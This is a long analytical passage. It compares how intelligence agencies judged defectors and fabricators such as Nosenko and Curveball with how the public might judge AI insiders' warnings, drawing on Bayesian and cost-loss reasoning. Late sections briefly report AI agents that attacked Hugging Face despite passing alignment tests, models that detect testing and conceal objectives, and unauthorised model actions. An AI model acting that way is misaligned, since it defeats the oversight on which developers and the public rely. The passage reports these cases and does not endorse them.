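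The KGB's losses were an unreliable test of a volunteer because nobody outside the KGB knew how much it was willing to lose. Bagley could always reply that a larger sacrifice must be hiding a more important agent. A small loss doesn't prove deception either, because a genuine volunteer may know very little.

An analyst can test whether a source is a plant by predicting what would happen if he were, and then checking. The Monster Plot theory implied that Nosenko would eventually confess, that investigators would find a traitor inside the CIA, and that his leads would point to agents the KGB no longer needed. Under years of pressure, he confessed only to some self-serving lies. Investigators found no such traitor, and several of his leads exposed valuable agents. But nobody had written the predictions down, so the theory's supporters could explain away each failure.

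The plan to bring Zhomov out of the Soviet Union was a test of this kind. A man who wanted to leave would probably have turned up, or at least agreed to another route. Three years of reading his messages had not settled whether he was genuine, but the test settled it in a few days.

Heuer recommended using all five methods because each leads an officer to collect different evidence. Bagley and Solie each used a method that produced evidence for what he already believed. Bagley's staff looked for anomalies, so they questioned Nosenko harshly, which confused him and produced more anomalies. Solie looked for valuable information, and his friendly questioning produced more of it.

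### Bagley's dissent

Bagley never accepted the verdict. In 1981, nine years after he retired, he sent the CIA's new director a long study arguing that Nosenko was a plant. Another officer examined the study for the agency and rejected it point by point. Bagley made his case again in his 2007 book *Spy Wars*. The Washington Times (2007) said his history of Soviet deception alone was worth the price of the book, but also recommended Heuer's article as one of the best rebuttals.

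He had some good arguments. Nosenko's account of Oswald was never satisfactory. A congressional committee declared itself "certain" that he had lied about it, according to MuckRock's *CIA abandoned logic to clear Soviet defector Yuri Nosenko*. Even John Hart, who led the 1976 review that cleared Nosenko, told Congress that this part of his story was "incredible". Heuer thought Hart's report did not really answer the case against Nosenko. Hart considered Bagley and his colleagues so discredited by their treatment of Nosenko as a prisoner that he saw no need to deal with their arguments in detail. That treatment was a disgrace, but it was not evidence about whether Nosenko was a plant.

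Zhomov's case gives Bagley his best support. Nosenko had said that the KGB caught Popov by treating an American's clothes with a powder that let it trace his letters. Bagley suspected that this was a cover story to protect a traitor in the CIA. Twenty-five years later, the KGB used a staff officer to tell the CIA that good surveillance had caught the CIA's agents, and this time there was a traitor. So the kind of operation Bagley feared was possible, and the 1976 report was too confident in calling its probability negligible.

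It does not follow that Nosenko was part of a deception. Zhomov stayed in Moscow, where the KGB could control him, and gave away little, whereas Nosenko spent years in American hands and gave away a great deal. Later defectors and agents reported that his defection had genuinely distressed the KGB, and none described a deception on the scale that Bagley imagined. For Bagley to be right, the KGB would have had to hide the plan from most of its own officers for decades. A genuine source can still be wrong, and it is much more likely that Nosenko was a real defector who exaggerated what he knew, including about Oswald.

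The CIA's reaction against Angleton, who left in 1974, also did damage. Redmond thought it destroyed counterintelligence at the agency and let real spies go undetected. An editor's introduction to Heuer's article suggests that clearing Nosenko so persuasively contributed to years of reluctance to suspect Ames.

In 1991 the CIA formally introduced an Agent Validation System, a standard review of whether an opponent controls a source. Orleans lists six traditional checks: comparing the source's reports with those of others, setting him tasks, gathering information about him, giving him a lie detector test, watching him, and finding someone inside the opposing service who knows about him. The KGB could obstruct all six in Moscow, which is partly why it kept Zhomov there. Orleans also wants officers to repeat the checks, because an opponent can take control of a genuine source after he has passed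 them.

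## Curveball and the failure to weigh an interested source

Most of the CIA's traditional checks help it find out whether an opposing service controls a source. Nobody seems to have controlled Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer whom American intelligence called Curveball. He invented an account of germ factories on trucks, and it became one of the main public arguments for invading Iraq in 2003.

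In 2005 the Silberman–Robb commission, which President George W. Bush had appointed, explained how this happened. Its members did not interview al-Janabi or the German officers who handled him. Some of those officers gave their own account later that year in the Los Angeles Times' *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of ‘Curveball’*, and it differs from the commission's on some important points.

### An asylum seeker's story

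Al-Janabi applied for asylum in Germany in November 1999. He first told immigration officials that he had embezzled government money and faced prison or worse at home. They sent him to a refugee centre near Nuremberg, where many other Iraqis were waiting for visas. He then changed his story and told the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, that he had led a team that fitted out trucks to brew biological weapons. He said he had helped assemble one of these mobile plants in 1997 at Djerf al Nadaf, a group of warehouses outside Baghdad.

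Al-Janabi had a lot to gain. Germany gave Iraqi refugees the most generous benefits in Europe, and several hundred arrived each month. A former official of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's spy agency, who had helped question about 50 of them told the Los Angeles Times that they were good at telling questioners what they wanted to hear and that "Most of it was garbage". The BND gave al-Janabi a furnished flat, language lessons and enough money to live on without working. Von Hein (2018), in *The Iraq War*, writes that al-Janabi realised his status improved as he provided more information.

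The BND questioned him until September 2001 but refused to let the Americans do so, saying he hated them. He spoke a mixture of Arabic, English and, increasingly, German. The BND summarised the interviews in German. DIA officers in Munich translated the summaries into English and wrote summaries of their own. American analysts received 95 of these reports, and CIA artists turned his rough sketches into detailed drawings.

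Defense HUMINT, the DIA branch that distributed the reports, did not try to check al-Janabi. One of its officials told the commission that the branch was only a "conduit", and that a source was validated if analysts found his information credible. But analysts could judge from the reports only whether such a truck would work. They could not tell whether al-Janabi had been near one.

The American intelligence agencies became steadily more confident in their estimates. In 1999 they thought that Iraq was "probably" still working on biological weapons. In December 2000 they cited credible reporting from a single source that Iraq had made biological agents, but said they couldn't confirm it. By October 2002 al-Janabi had supplied nothing new for about a year, but that month a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' most authoritative joint judgement, stated with "high confidence" that Iraq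 had biological weapons.

On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that an eyewitness had supervised one of the mobile plants and had been there in 1998 when an accident killed 12 technicians. Al-Janabi's BND supervisor later said that al-Janabi had only reported rumours of an accident. The commission said he had claimed to be present. The BND had refused to give the CIA the original transcripts, which could have shown which account was right.

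### How the doubts were lost

In May 2000 an American doctor working for the CIA, whom the BND introduced as a German, took a sample of al-Janabi's blood to check for exposure to germ weapons. The results were inconclusive, but the doctor noticed that al-Janabi had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, though the BND had said he spoke none. In early 2001 the BND reported that he was "out of control" and that it couldn't find him. In April 2002 British intelligence told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

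None of this was strong evidence against him. A frightened but genuine defector might also drink too much and disappear. His English was a reason to be wary of the BND, which had kept the Americans away from him by falsely claiming that he didn't speak it.

Over lunch in the autumn of 2002, Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's European operations, asked a German official for access to al-Janabi. By Drumheller's account, the official replied that al-Janabi had suffered a breakdown and was probably a fabricator. Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, reports that George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time of the lunch, gave a different version in his memoir, in which the official later said he had warned only that nobody could verify this single source. Either warning should have been enough to rule out a judgment of "high confidence".

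One of Drumheller's officers, Margaret Henoch, did consider al-Janabi's motive. In an email on 19 December 2002, she wrote that he had been more forthcoming when he needed help resettling and might have been embellishing. At a meeting that day, she argued that the CIA should not rely on him. An analyst from the CIA's weapons analysis centre, WINPAC, replied that al-Janabi's information was detailed and technically accurate, and that another source supported it. At one of these meetings, according to the Los Angeles Times, the chief analyst said she had confirmed many of his details on the internet, and an operations officer replied that al-Janabi had got them there too.

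An assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, had called the 19 December meeting and summarized it in writing. He wrote that the intelligence agencies had judged al-Janabi credible after "an exhaustive review", and left the doubts until later. He also wrote that one reason to believe al-Janabi was that American contractors had replicated his design. FAS reports that the arms control expert Milton Leitenberg investigated this claim and concluded that nobody had produced a working copy.

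The next day August Hanning, the head of the BND, replied by letter to Tenet's request to use the information publicly. According to CBS News' *Faulty Intel Source "Curve Ball" Revealed*, he called the information "plausible and believable" but said that attempts to verify it had failed. He allowed Tenet to use it as long as Tenet protected the source. Tenet says he never saw the letter.

Drumheller says he warned McLaughlin in person before Powell's speech, and Tenet by telephone the night before it. McLaughlin told the commission he remembered no such warning, and Tenet said the call had been about something else. *Statement of John E. McLaughlin* (2005) argues that if a German official had called al-Janabi a possible fabricator, someone should have issued a formal notice immediately. This is a fair criticism of Drumheller's division, but McLaughlin's own assistant had held a meeting about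 al-Janabi's reliability, and McLaughlin asked the WINPAC analyst for reassurance.

The commission found that the doubts became milder as officers wrote them down and passed them up the CIA's chain of command. Drumheller had not treated the German warning as urgent because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence for the mobile plants. The October estimate had not made clear to policymakers how heavily it relied on al-Janabi, and the commission found no evidence that anyone had told Powell about the doubts.

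### The wall at Djerf al Nadaf

Al-Janabi helped the BND build a scale model of Djerf al Nadaf, which showed trucks entering a warehouse at one end and leaving at the other. Satellite photographs showed a wall across their path. Two foreign intelligence services had pointed this out by the end of 2001, but American analysts suggested that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites. They had some reason to think so, because the Iraqis had apparently broken and rebuilt part of the wall before.

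UN inspectors reached the site three days after Powell's speech. According to the Los Angeles Times, the microbiologist Rocco Casagrande took samples there, which showed no trace of germ weapons. The inspectors also found that the wall was solid and that there were no doors for the trucks. The invasion began less than six weeks later.

Investigators who reached Baghdad after the invasion found al-Janabi's personnel file. His employer had fired him in 1995, around the time he said work on the trucks began. He had finished last in his engineering class, not first as he claimed. Travel records later showed that he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. He didn't know about the wall because it was built in 1997, after he had left the site.

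The BND finally let a CIA officer question al-Janabi in March 2004. When the officer showed him pictures of the wall, he accused the CIA of doctoring them and eventually refused to say any more. In the memo *Results of Direct CIA Contact with BND Source "Curveball"*, the CIA reported that he seemed to be telling a well-rehearsed story. The CIA withdrew his reports that May.

Before the war, analysts had also misread the failure to find the trucks. In 2001 a CIA memo to a senior policymaker took years of fruitless UN searches as a sign that the mobile plants were "well hidden". Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the trucks exist, and a 70% chance that any one search would miss them if they do. After one failed search, he should lower his estimate to 51%, and after five independent failures to 20%. A failed search is weaker evidence against the trucks if they are easy to hide,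 but it can never be evidence that they exist.

### The Iraqi National Congress source

The October 2002 estimate attributed its claim about the mobile plants to multiple sources. Al-Janabi had provided about 100 reports on them, and three other people had provided one each. One of the three took back his statement a year later.

Another source was a former major in Iraqi intelligence. The Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group led by Ahmad Chalabi that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein, had brought him to the DIA's attention. He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to build mobile laboratories. Soon after his first interview in February 2002, the CIA and a foreign service judged him a fabricator, and in May Defense HUMINT issued a notice warning other agencies about him.

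But Defense HUMINT never withdrew the major's report or attached the notice to it. Analysts who found the report in a database had to remember that a warning existed and realise that it applied to this unnamed source. They began using the report again in July, and it went into the October estimate and then into Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two of the meetings where Powell's team checked the speech, but he did not realise that the information came from the major.

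Intelligence officers had questioned the major and reached the right conclusion about him, but their agencies still told the world that his story was true. A link in the database might have prevented this, but a better understanding of the INC's motives would not have.

Suspicion of the INC's motives also led investigators towards a wrong explanation of al-Janabi. His brother had been one of Chalabi's bodyguards, so American and German officials feared that the INC had coached him. The commission reported that the CIA's post-war investigations found no evidence of coaching, though the CIA's 2004 memo had left the possibility open. The New York Sun's *Libya May Be Hiding Germs, Chemicals, Report Warns* quotes Chalabi welcoming the commission's report as "a vindication of the INC". This was an overstatement, because the October estimate had used two INC sources whom the CIA later judged to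 be fabricators.

### The motive he gave

Al-Janabi insisted for years that he had told the truth, but in February 2011 he admitted to The Guardian that he had made up the mobile weapons plants. Arab News quotes him as saying of Saddam, "I wanted to get rid of him and now I had this chance." He later told the BBC that his main purpose was "to topple the tyrant", according to the NZ Herald. *Ein Haus der Lüge* (Logan, 2011) notes that he denied that the story was connected to his asylum claim.

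The CIA thought al-Janabi had lied to get asylum, and the timing supports this. He first mentioned the trucks while he was one of many Iraqis waiting for a visa, and he largely stopped cooperating in 2001 after Germany granted him asylum. Saddam was still in power, so someone who mainly wanted to bring him down would have had good reason to keep talking. Al-Janabi also had an interest in his new explanation, since lying to bring down a dictator looks better than lying to get a visa. But he may well have wanted both asylum and Saddam's removal.

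His confession is believable mainly because travel records had contradicted his story seven years earlier. An intelligence officer in 2000 would not have needed to know which motive was real, because either could have led Curveball to describe the trucks whether or not they existed. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, this means a high value of *a*.

### The receivers' wish to believe

Al-Janabi told American analysts what they already suspected. They had badly underestimated Iraq's biological weapons before the 1991 Gulf War, and UN inspectors had speculated since 1992 that Iraq might be using mobile plants. American and other spy agencies were desperate for new sources after the inspectors left Iraq in 1998, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. The commission concluded that the analysts were too attached to a source who supported their assumptions.

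WINPAC's analysts trusted Curveball because he gave so much technical detail. The Los Angeles Times reports that the gaps in his knowledge also helped convince people, because a liar might have claimed to know more. Either argument might be reasonable alone, but together they meant that almost anything he said could count in his favor. The CIA's investigators had made the opposite mistake with Nosenko, treating nearly everything he said as a sign of guilt.

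By December 2002 WINPAC had another reason to defend al-Janabi, because it had used his reports in the October estimate. Some of its managers still resisted admitting the error after the war. An analyst known as Jerry, who had been one of al-Janabi's champions, led the team that investigated him in Baghdad and came back convinced that al-Janabi had lied. Jerry's office director accused him of "making waves" and being "biased", and he had to leave WINPAC. The director was questioning the motives of an insider who had brought evidence, even though any bias Jerry had should have made him defend al-Janabi.

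The commission found that political pressure had not distorted the intelligence, but it had no authority to investigate how policymakers used that intelligence. When the doctor who had met Curveball raised his concerns shortly before Powell's speech, his supervisor replied that the war would happen whatever Curveball had said. The supervisor later told Senate investigators that this was only his opinion. Drumheller told CBS News that without Curveball, the administration would probably have found another argument for war. If he was right, better checks might have kept the claim about the trucks out of Powell's speech without preventing the invasion.

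### What attention to motive could have done

Al-Janabi's wish for asylum was weak evidence that he was lying. A real weapons engineer fleeing Iraq would also have wanted a visa and a flat, and might have become less helpful once he had them. At the December meeting, Henoch gave a better reason for suspicion, which was that his reports had improved markedly over time. A witness's memory doesn't usually get better, although a nervous witness may hold things back at first.

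Bovens and Hartmann's formula shows how much difference closer attention to motive could have made. Suppose an analyst in 2000 thought it 50% likely that Iraq had mobile plants, and set *a* at 0.5. If he considered al-Janabi 80% likely to be reliable, the reports should have raised his belief to 90%. If he remembered how many asylum seekers exaggerate and lowered al-Janabi's reliability to 20%, his belief should have risen only to 60%. An estimate based on a 60% belief could not have expressed "high confidence", which alone would have been a great improvement. But even if he had given al-Janabi no credit, his belief would have stayed at 50%.

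The agencies could only learn that the story was false by checking it. Before the war, they could have taken the wall seriously, pressed the BND much harder for access to al-Janabi, and given more weight to his former boss, Basil al-Sa'ati, who had left Iraq in 1999 and whom British intelligence questioned. When CBS News later asked al-Sa'ati about the alleged weapons work, he called it a "Big lie" and said the site had been a plant for purifying seed. But he had an obvious motive to deny it too, because al-Janabi had accused him of helping to run the programme. The personnel file was more useful because nobody had written it to influence this dispute, but it was in a government storeroom in Baghdad, which American investigators could not reach until after the invasion.

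## Where the comparison between defectors and AI employees holds

An AI employee who warns the public is like a defector in that each describes a closed organisation to people who can't look inside it. But the CIA's methods for judging defectors also depend on who might have sent them, what they report and how long officers can question them, and AI insiders often differ from defectors in these respects.

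### Who would send a false insider

The KGB sent dangles, agents who posed as volunteers or defectors, partly to find out how the CIA worked. A company that planted an employee to frighten the public would learn nothing similar, so a staged resignation would be closer to a planted newspaper story. Someone would still have to arrange it, such as the employer, a rival or a campaign group.

If Anthropic sent Coxon, it gave away no secrets. By that measure he looks as suspicious as Zhomov, who gave the CIA little that the KGB still needed. But a company can be harmed without losing a secret. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) points out that Anthropic was about to publish its prospectus, the document that describes a company to investors before it sells shares. Bankers had discussed a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and no underwriter would have wanted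 headlines about an alignment lead who said there was no plan. The article also concedes that talk of danger had helped Anthropic for years by setting it apart as the careful company.

The prospectus, published on 26 October, contains support for both views. Anthropic told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Risks took up 93 of its 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's filing (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). But Anthropic also presented the share sale as a step towards reducing those risks, which gives a worried investor a reason to buy. The law requires companies to disclose risks, and disclosing a danger makes it harder for investors to sue over it. The passage on extinction is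 therefore weak evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe.

Coxon's thread was more damaging, because he said Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. The company cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when to slow down in response, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. Anthropic had little apparent reason to arrange an accusation that it would have to rebut just before selling shares.

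A rival might have gained from the accusation, but Coxon also attacked OpenAI, and the ban he suggested would hurt any company that builds advanced AI. A campaign group would have given away nothing and gained a great deal. Harm to AI companies can't show whether a campaign group arranged a warning, so an investigator would need to find messages or payments.

### Matching the charges to types of source

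Each charge against AI insiders resembles a problem that intelligence officers know, and each calls for a different check.

| Charge | Nearest type of source | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| A company or campaign staged the warning | Dangle, such as Zhomov | Instructions, payments, and the harm done to the supposed sender |
| The speaker invented or inflated it for personal gain | Fabricator, such as Curveball | Records and witnesses that could contradict the story |
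| The speaker's ideology produced it | Honest but mistaken source, such as Golitsyn | What the speaker saw, separated from what the speaker concluded |
| The speaker has a grievance | No single type | Whether the warning came before the quarrel |

Critics who suspect the wrong type of motive can waste their effort. American and German officials looked for someone who had coached Curveball, although his own wishes were enough to explain his story. Likewise, proof that nobody paid an AI researcher does not answer a charge of ideology. Golitsyn seems to have believed his theory about false defectors, and it did great damage because Angleton believed it too.

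AI companies' defenders use a researcher's grievance as a reason to disbelieve her, whereas intelligence officers find a defector with a grievance easier to believe. The KGB presumably expected Zhomov's invented marital troubles to make his offer to the CIA more convincing, because contented officers seldom betray their service.

### Facts and forecasts

Defectors mostly report things that have already happened or already exist, so others can check their claims in a way that nobody can check a forecast of human extinction. When Nosenko said where the microphones were in the American embassy, the State Department could tear out the walls and look for them.

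AI insiders often make factual claims and forecasts in the same testimony. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, told a subcommittee that AI already writes almost all the code at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. He also guessed that there was a 50% chance of AI doing the whole research process by the end of 2028. Company records could confirm the claim about code. The guess about 2028 depends on his judgement, and even after that year ends, a single outcome will be weak evidence of whether 50% was the right number.

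Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, gave similarly mixed testimony to the New York City Council on 5 October. *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026) reports that he put the chance of an AI takeover at about one in three. He also described trying to change a Pentagon contract that he said had no restrictions on "killer robots or mass spying". He had sent 25 pages of contract language and oversight measures to Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed the proposals to two policy executives, and Turner said Google signed the contract before the executives had finished evaluating them. Emails could be used to check his account of the contract, but not his estimate of the risk of a takeover.

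Coxon told The Wall Street Journal that in the most aggressive scenarios, things could be out of control by the end of 2027. State of AI calls this a testable prediction, but it is harder to test than it sounds. If 2027 ends quietly, Coxon can fairly say that the most aggressive scenarios did not happen.

His account of Anthropic's conduct was also partly a forecast. He had seen no compromise on safety there, but told Axios that "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". An investigation that found no cut corners would therefore not contradict him. An intelligence officer would probably record the observation separately from the prediction about competition, and the public would benefit from doing the same.

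### Questioning and checking

Solie questioned Nosenko for nine months, while Kokotajlo's opening statement to the Senate lasted five minutes. The New York council, which rarely issues subpoenas, subpoenaed Kokotajlo and Turner, while Coxon came voluntarily. Kokotajlo had long spoken publicly about the same dangers, so the subpoena is weak evidence that he didn't want publicity.

The public can't always question the other side either. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the subcommittee's chairman, Josh Hawley, said Sam Altman had declined an invitation to appear. At the New York hearing, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google couldn't say how big the risk was.

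Private questioning has its own weakness, because the few people who know about a source may want to protect him, as some of Zhomov's managers did. Coxon, by contrast, can't control who reads his claims, and any former colleague who thinks he is wrong can say so.

The public also has the kind of records that the CIA could not get from Moscow. Anthropic told investors that its models "write a large and growing share of our code" and increasingly do its research, including safety research. This supports much of what Kokotajlo said about code, though "large" is less than "almost all". The statement is better evidence than the prospectus's passage on extinction, because a false claim about the company's present work would be easier to disprove. Coxon went further and told the council that people no longer check the AI's code very carefully. An outside auditor could test that by comparing a sample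 of the code with records of who reviewed it.

In September, OpenAI itself announced six new cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models, according to PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns* (2026). These cases make it harder to say that insiders imagined the problem, though they don't show that it will end in extinction.

Published safety tests may be a less reliable check. Kokotajlo told the council that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had "reasonable-looking scores" on tests of their alignment, and that OpenAI took days to discover what they had done. If he is right, anyone who checked a warning about those agents against their scores would have wrongly concluded that the warning was exaggerated. Coxon says models now detect when people are testing them. If so, they are in much the same position as Zhomov, who passed a test that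 the KGB probably knew about. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that models have become better at concealing their objectives and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

### Two ways to be wrong

A listener can reject a true warning or accept a false one. The CIA made the first error when it imprisoned Nosenko, a real defector, and the second when it relied on Curveball's false story. People also have different incentives to avoid each error. The Soufan Center, a security research group, complains that policymakers and analysts are too often better off being alarmist and wrong.

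Weather forecasters have a simple rule for choosing between these errors. Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L if the danger is real, and let p be the probability that it is real. Taking the precaution costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs pL on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking when pL is greater than C, or:

p > C/L

The statisticians Roulston and Smith apply the rule to Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. Answering the boy's call costs six villagers an hour's work each, or $60 in total at $10 an hour. A wolf that takes three sheep costs them $600. The boy should therefore call if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance of a wolf. As many as nine in ten of his calls might then be false alarms, but the villagers in the fable stopped coming after two or three.

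If an inquiry into an AI company could prevent a loss 50 times its cost, it is worth holding once the probability of danger passes 2%. In the earlier example of an escaped AI system, with *a* at 0.5, an employee's report raised the hearer's belief from 10% to 14%, though he thought she was only 20% likely to be reliable. His belief was already well above 2% before her report, so he should support the inquiry whatever he thinks of her motives.

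Her motives matter more to someone who starts below the threshold. With *a* still at 0.5, a hearer who starts at 0.5% should rise to about 4.3% and want an inquiry if he thinks she is 80% likely to be reliable. If he thinks she is only 20% likely to be reliable, he should rise to about 0.7% and oppose one. So a dispute about her motives can determine whether a sceptic wants an inquiry, while making no difference to someone who was already moderately worried.

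These figures make an inquiry look somewhat more worthwhile than it is, because an inquiry prevents harm only if it finds the danger and someone acts on the findings. If that would happen only half the time, the threshold doubles to 4%. Any later precautions would also have costs.

False alarms also make people stop listening, which the simple rule leaves out. Roulston and Smith modeled this by assuming that people obey fewer warnings when forecasters set a low threshold for issuing them. In their simplest version, where every forecast probability is equally common and precautions are very cheap, forecasters do best to wait until they are about 58% sure before issuing a warning. Britain's severe weather service used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings. For rare events and an impatient public, though, raising the threshold saved less than 5% of the average cost.

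The lesson of the boy who cried wolf is advice for someone deciding whether to issue a warning. An insider might reasonably keep quiet about a 5% danger to protect her credibility, but if she does warn the government, it should still investigate. The villagers could also see that there was no wolf, whereas if AI companies take precautions and no catastrophe follows, people will disagree about whether the precautions worked or the danger was never there.

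### The largest loss wins

The obvious objection to the rule is that a speaker can lower the threshold by naming a bigger loss. If L is 5,000 instead of 50, the probability needed to justify the inquiry is only 0.02%. Someone who counts all the people who might live in the future can make L so large that almost any probability is enough, and evidence then hardly matters.

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, takes this to an absurd conclusion. A mugger with no weapon asks the philosopher Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal, and promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Pascal thinks there is only one chance in 10 quadrillion that the mugger can and will do so. But multiplying the two numbers gives an expected 100 happy days, which is more than the one day the wallet is worth, so he hands it over.

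The philosopher Peter Baumann replies that Pascal should find the promise less likely as it gets bigger. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that if the mugger has magic, he can presumably deliver a large reward as easily as a small one. Both points apply to AI. A hearer should want more evidence for extinction than for a serious cyberattack, because many more things have to go wrong. But some of the steps are the same, so evidence that AI agents can take over computer networks should make him more worried about both.

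Most insiders' warnings are not muggings in Bostrom's sense, since Hubinger's 10% is far higher than one in 10 quadrillion. The political version of the objection is more relevant. According to Ron Suskind's book *The One Percent Doctrine*, Vice President Dick Cheney said in 2001 that if there was a 1% chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, "we have to treat it as a certainty in terms of ...". Washington Monthly (2006) objected that nearly anything has a 1% chance of happening, so officials could use the doctrine to ignore analysis they disliked.

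Acting on a 1% chance can make sense, as can acting on an even lower one, as ABC News' *Who's Counting* observes. Cheney's mistakes were to treat 1% as a certainty, which removes p from the calculation, and to leave out C, the cost of the response. Jeremy Waldron, reviewing Cass Sunstein's *Worst-Case Scenarios* in the London Review of Books, describes Sunstein's complaint that the doctrine pays too little attention to this cost. The response can itself be a catastrophe, as Waldron says of the invasion of Iraq.

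People on the other side of the AI debate can also point to an enormous loss. The senators at the September hearing disagreed about whether slowing AI would hand China the lead, and someone who fears Chinese domination could use the C/L rule to justify going faster. If both sides can assume losses of any size, the rule can't settle the dispute, and they have to go back to arguing about how likely each outcome is.

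### Costlier steps need more evidence

A better reply to the objection is that costlier steps should require stronger evidence. The costs in this table are invented, but they show how much the choice of step matters.

| Step | Cost (C) | Threshold if L = 50 | Threshold if L = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official inquiry | 1 | 2% | 0.02% |
| Outside evaluators in every company | 4 | 8% | 0.08% |
| Temporary ban on better models | 25 | 50% | 0.5% |

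If the loss is 50, a hearer whose belief is 14% should support an inquiry and outside evaluators but not a ban. If the loss is 5,000, he should apparently support the ban too, so the C/L rule alone doesn't stop someone with a frightening enough story from justifying a drastic step.

Starting with an inquiry may make a ban unnecessary. A ban now costs 25, while an inquiry costs 1. If the inquiry could reliably discover whether the danger was real, and nothing bad happened in the meantime, the hearer could impose a ban only if the danger was confirmed. With a 14% chance that the danger is real, this would cost an average of 1 + 0.14 × 25, or 4.5. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the C/L model to choices of this kind. Whether to wait depends partly on what acting early would gain and how much the next forecast is likely to improve.

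Waiting for an inquiry is dangerous if the catastrophe could come first. With a loss of 5,000, the ban has the lower expected loss if a real danger has more than about a 3% chance of striking before the inquiry ends. Amodei's fear of a much more capable swarm within six to twelve months therefore matters as much as his estimate of the overall risk, and an inquiry that takes two years would help little.

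Legislators have begun with less drastic steps. *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that the Senate was already investigating OpenAI two days after Coxon resigned. Hawley also suggested making developers pay for the damage their systems cause: "if you break it, you pay for it." Companies whose systems do no damage would pay little, so legislators could support this rule without believing Coxon's forecast. But the rule would not work for the largest losses. Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and after an extinction there would be nobody to compensate.

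A short pause while investigators work would make it less dangerous to wait for their findings, and would be less disruptive than an open-ended ban. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' unauthorised actions. A government could require the same after a serious incident, and decide beforehand which findings would end the pause and which would extend it. Otherwise each side could read the results as proof of what it already believed, as the CIA's officers did with Nosenko.

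## Forfeited equity and careers as signals of sincerity

When Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic before any of his shares vested, or became his own, he was offering the loss as a reason to believe him. Economists call such an act a costly signal, one that shows someone holds a belief or has a quality because people without it would find the sacrifice too great. The public can often find out what an insider gave up, even though it can't question her for nine months as the CIA questioned Nosenko.

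### Spence's condition

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when a costly act is informative. He imagined employers who can't tell good workers from poor ones when they hire. A good worker is worth 2 to an employer and a poor one is worth 1. A year of education costs a poor worker 1, counting effort as well as fees, but costs a good worker half as much because he finds studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with enough education and 1 to everyone else, so qualifying raises a worker's pay by 1.

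If employers require a year and a half of education, a poor worker would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so he doesn't get the qualification. A good worker spends 0.75 for the same gain, so he does. Employers can therefore identify good workers by the qualification, even if the course taught them nothing useful. This wouldn't work if employers required six months, because everyone would qualify, or three years, because nobody would.

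In the same way, an act separates believers from pretenders when:

cost to a believer < reward for the act < cost to a pretender

Quitting can meet this condition because someone who expects a catastrophe should value future shares less. Suppose an employee would forfeit $1 million in shares by quitting, and she values being believed by the public at $500,000. If she doesn't believe her own warning, she would lose more than she gained by quitting. If she thinks there is a 70% chance that everyone will be dead before she can spend the money, the shares are worth only $300,000 to her, so she would quit. If she put that chance at Hubinger's 10%, the shares would still be worth $900,000 to her, and she would keep them.

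A belief in powerful AI can also make the shares more valuable. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 30%, and expects the shares to be worth five times as much if it doesn't happen, should value $1 million in shares at $3.5 million. In that case, believers differ from pretenders mainly in what they gain by quitting and warning the public. Unlike a pretender, a believer no longer has to help build something she fears, and she may help save her own life if she persuades people.

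### From costs to odds

A signal can be useful even if it doesn't perfectly separate sincere critics from insincere ones. Suppose that 10% of sincere critics would forfeit their shares, but only 0.5% of insincere ones. Among 1,000 critics of each kind, 100 sincere and 5 insincere ones would forfeit. A listener who started with even odds that a critic was sincere should move to 20 to 1, or about 95%, after learning that the critic forfeited. One who started at 20% should move to about 83%. Nobody has measured either percentage, and the result depends heavily on the one for insincere critics. If it were 2%, even odds would become only 5 to 1.

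That percentage also depends on what the insincere critics want. Someone who exaggerates to raise the price of her shares has no reason to give them up, so a forfeiture is strong evidence against the charge of hype. It is weaker evidence against the charge of grievance, because angry people will often give up money to hurt someone. It doesn't answer the charge of ideology, since people who make that charge usually accept that the speaker is sincere.

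The anthropologist Joseph Henrich called such acts "credibility-enhancing displays" and studied how they affect an audience. In *The evolution of costly displays, cooperation and religion* (2009), he argued that people are wary of mere words. They adopt a belief more readily from someone whose actions would be against his interests if he didn't hold it, such as a man who says a mushroom is safe and then eats it. Henrich used this to help explain how religions spread, including through martyrs. Martyrs have died for beliefs that contradict one another, so a display can persuade people that a belief is true when it shows only that the person sincerely holds it.

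### Vesting and the price of criticism

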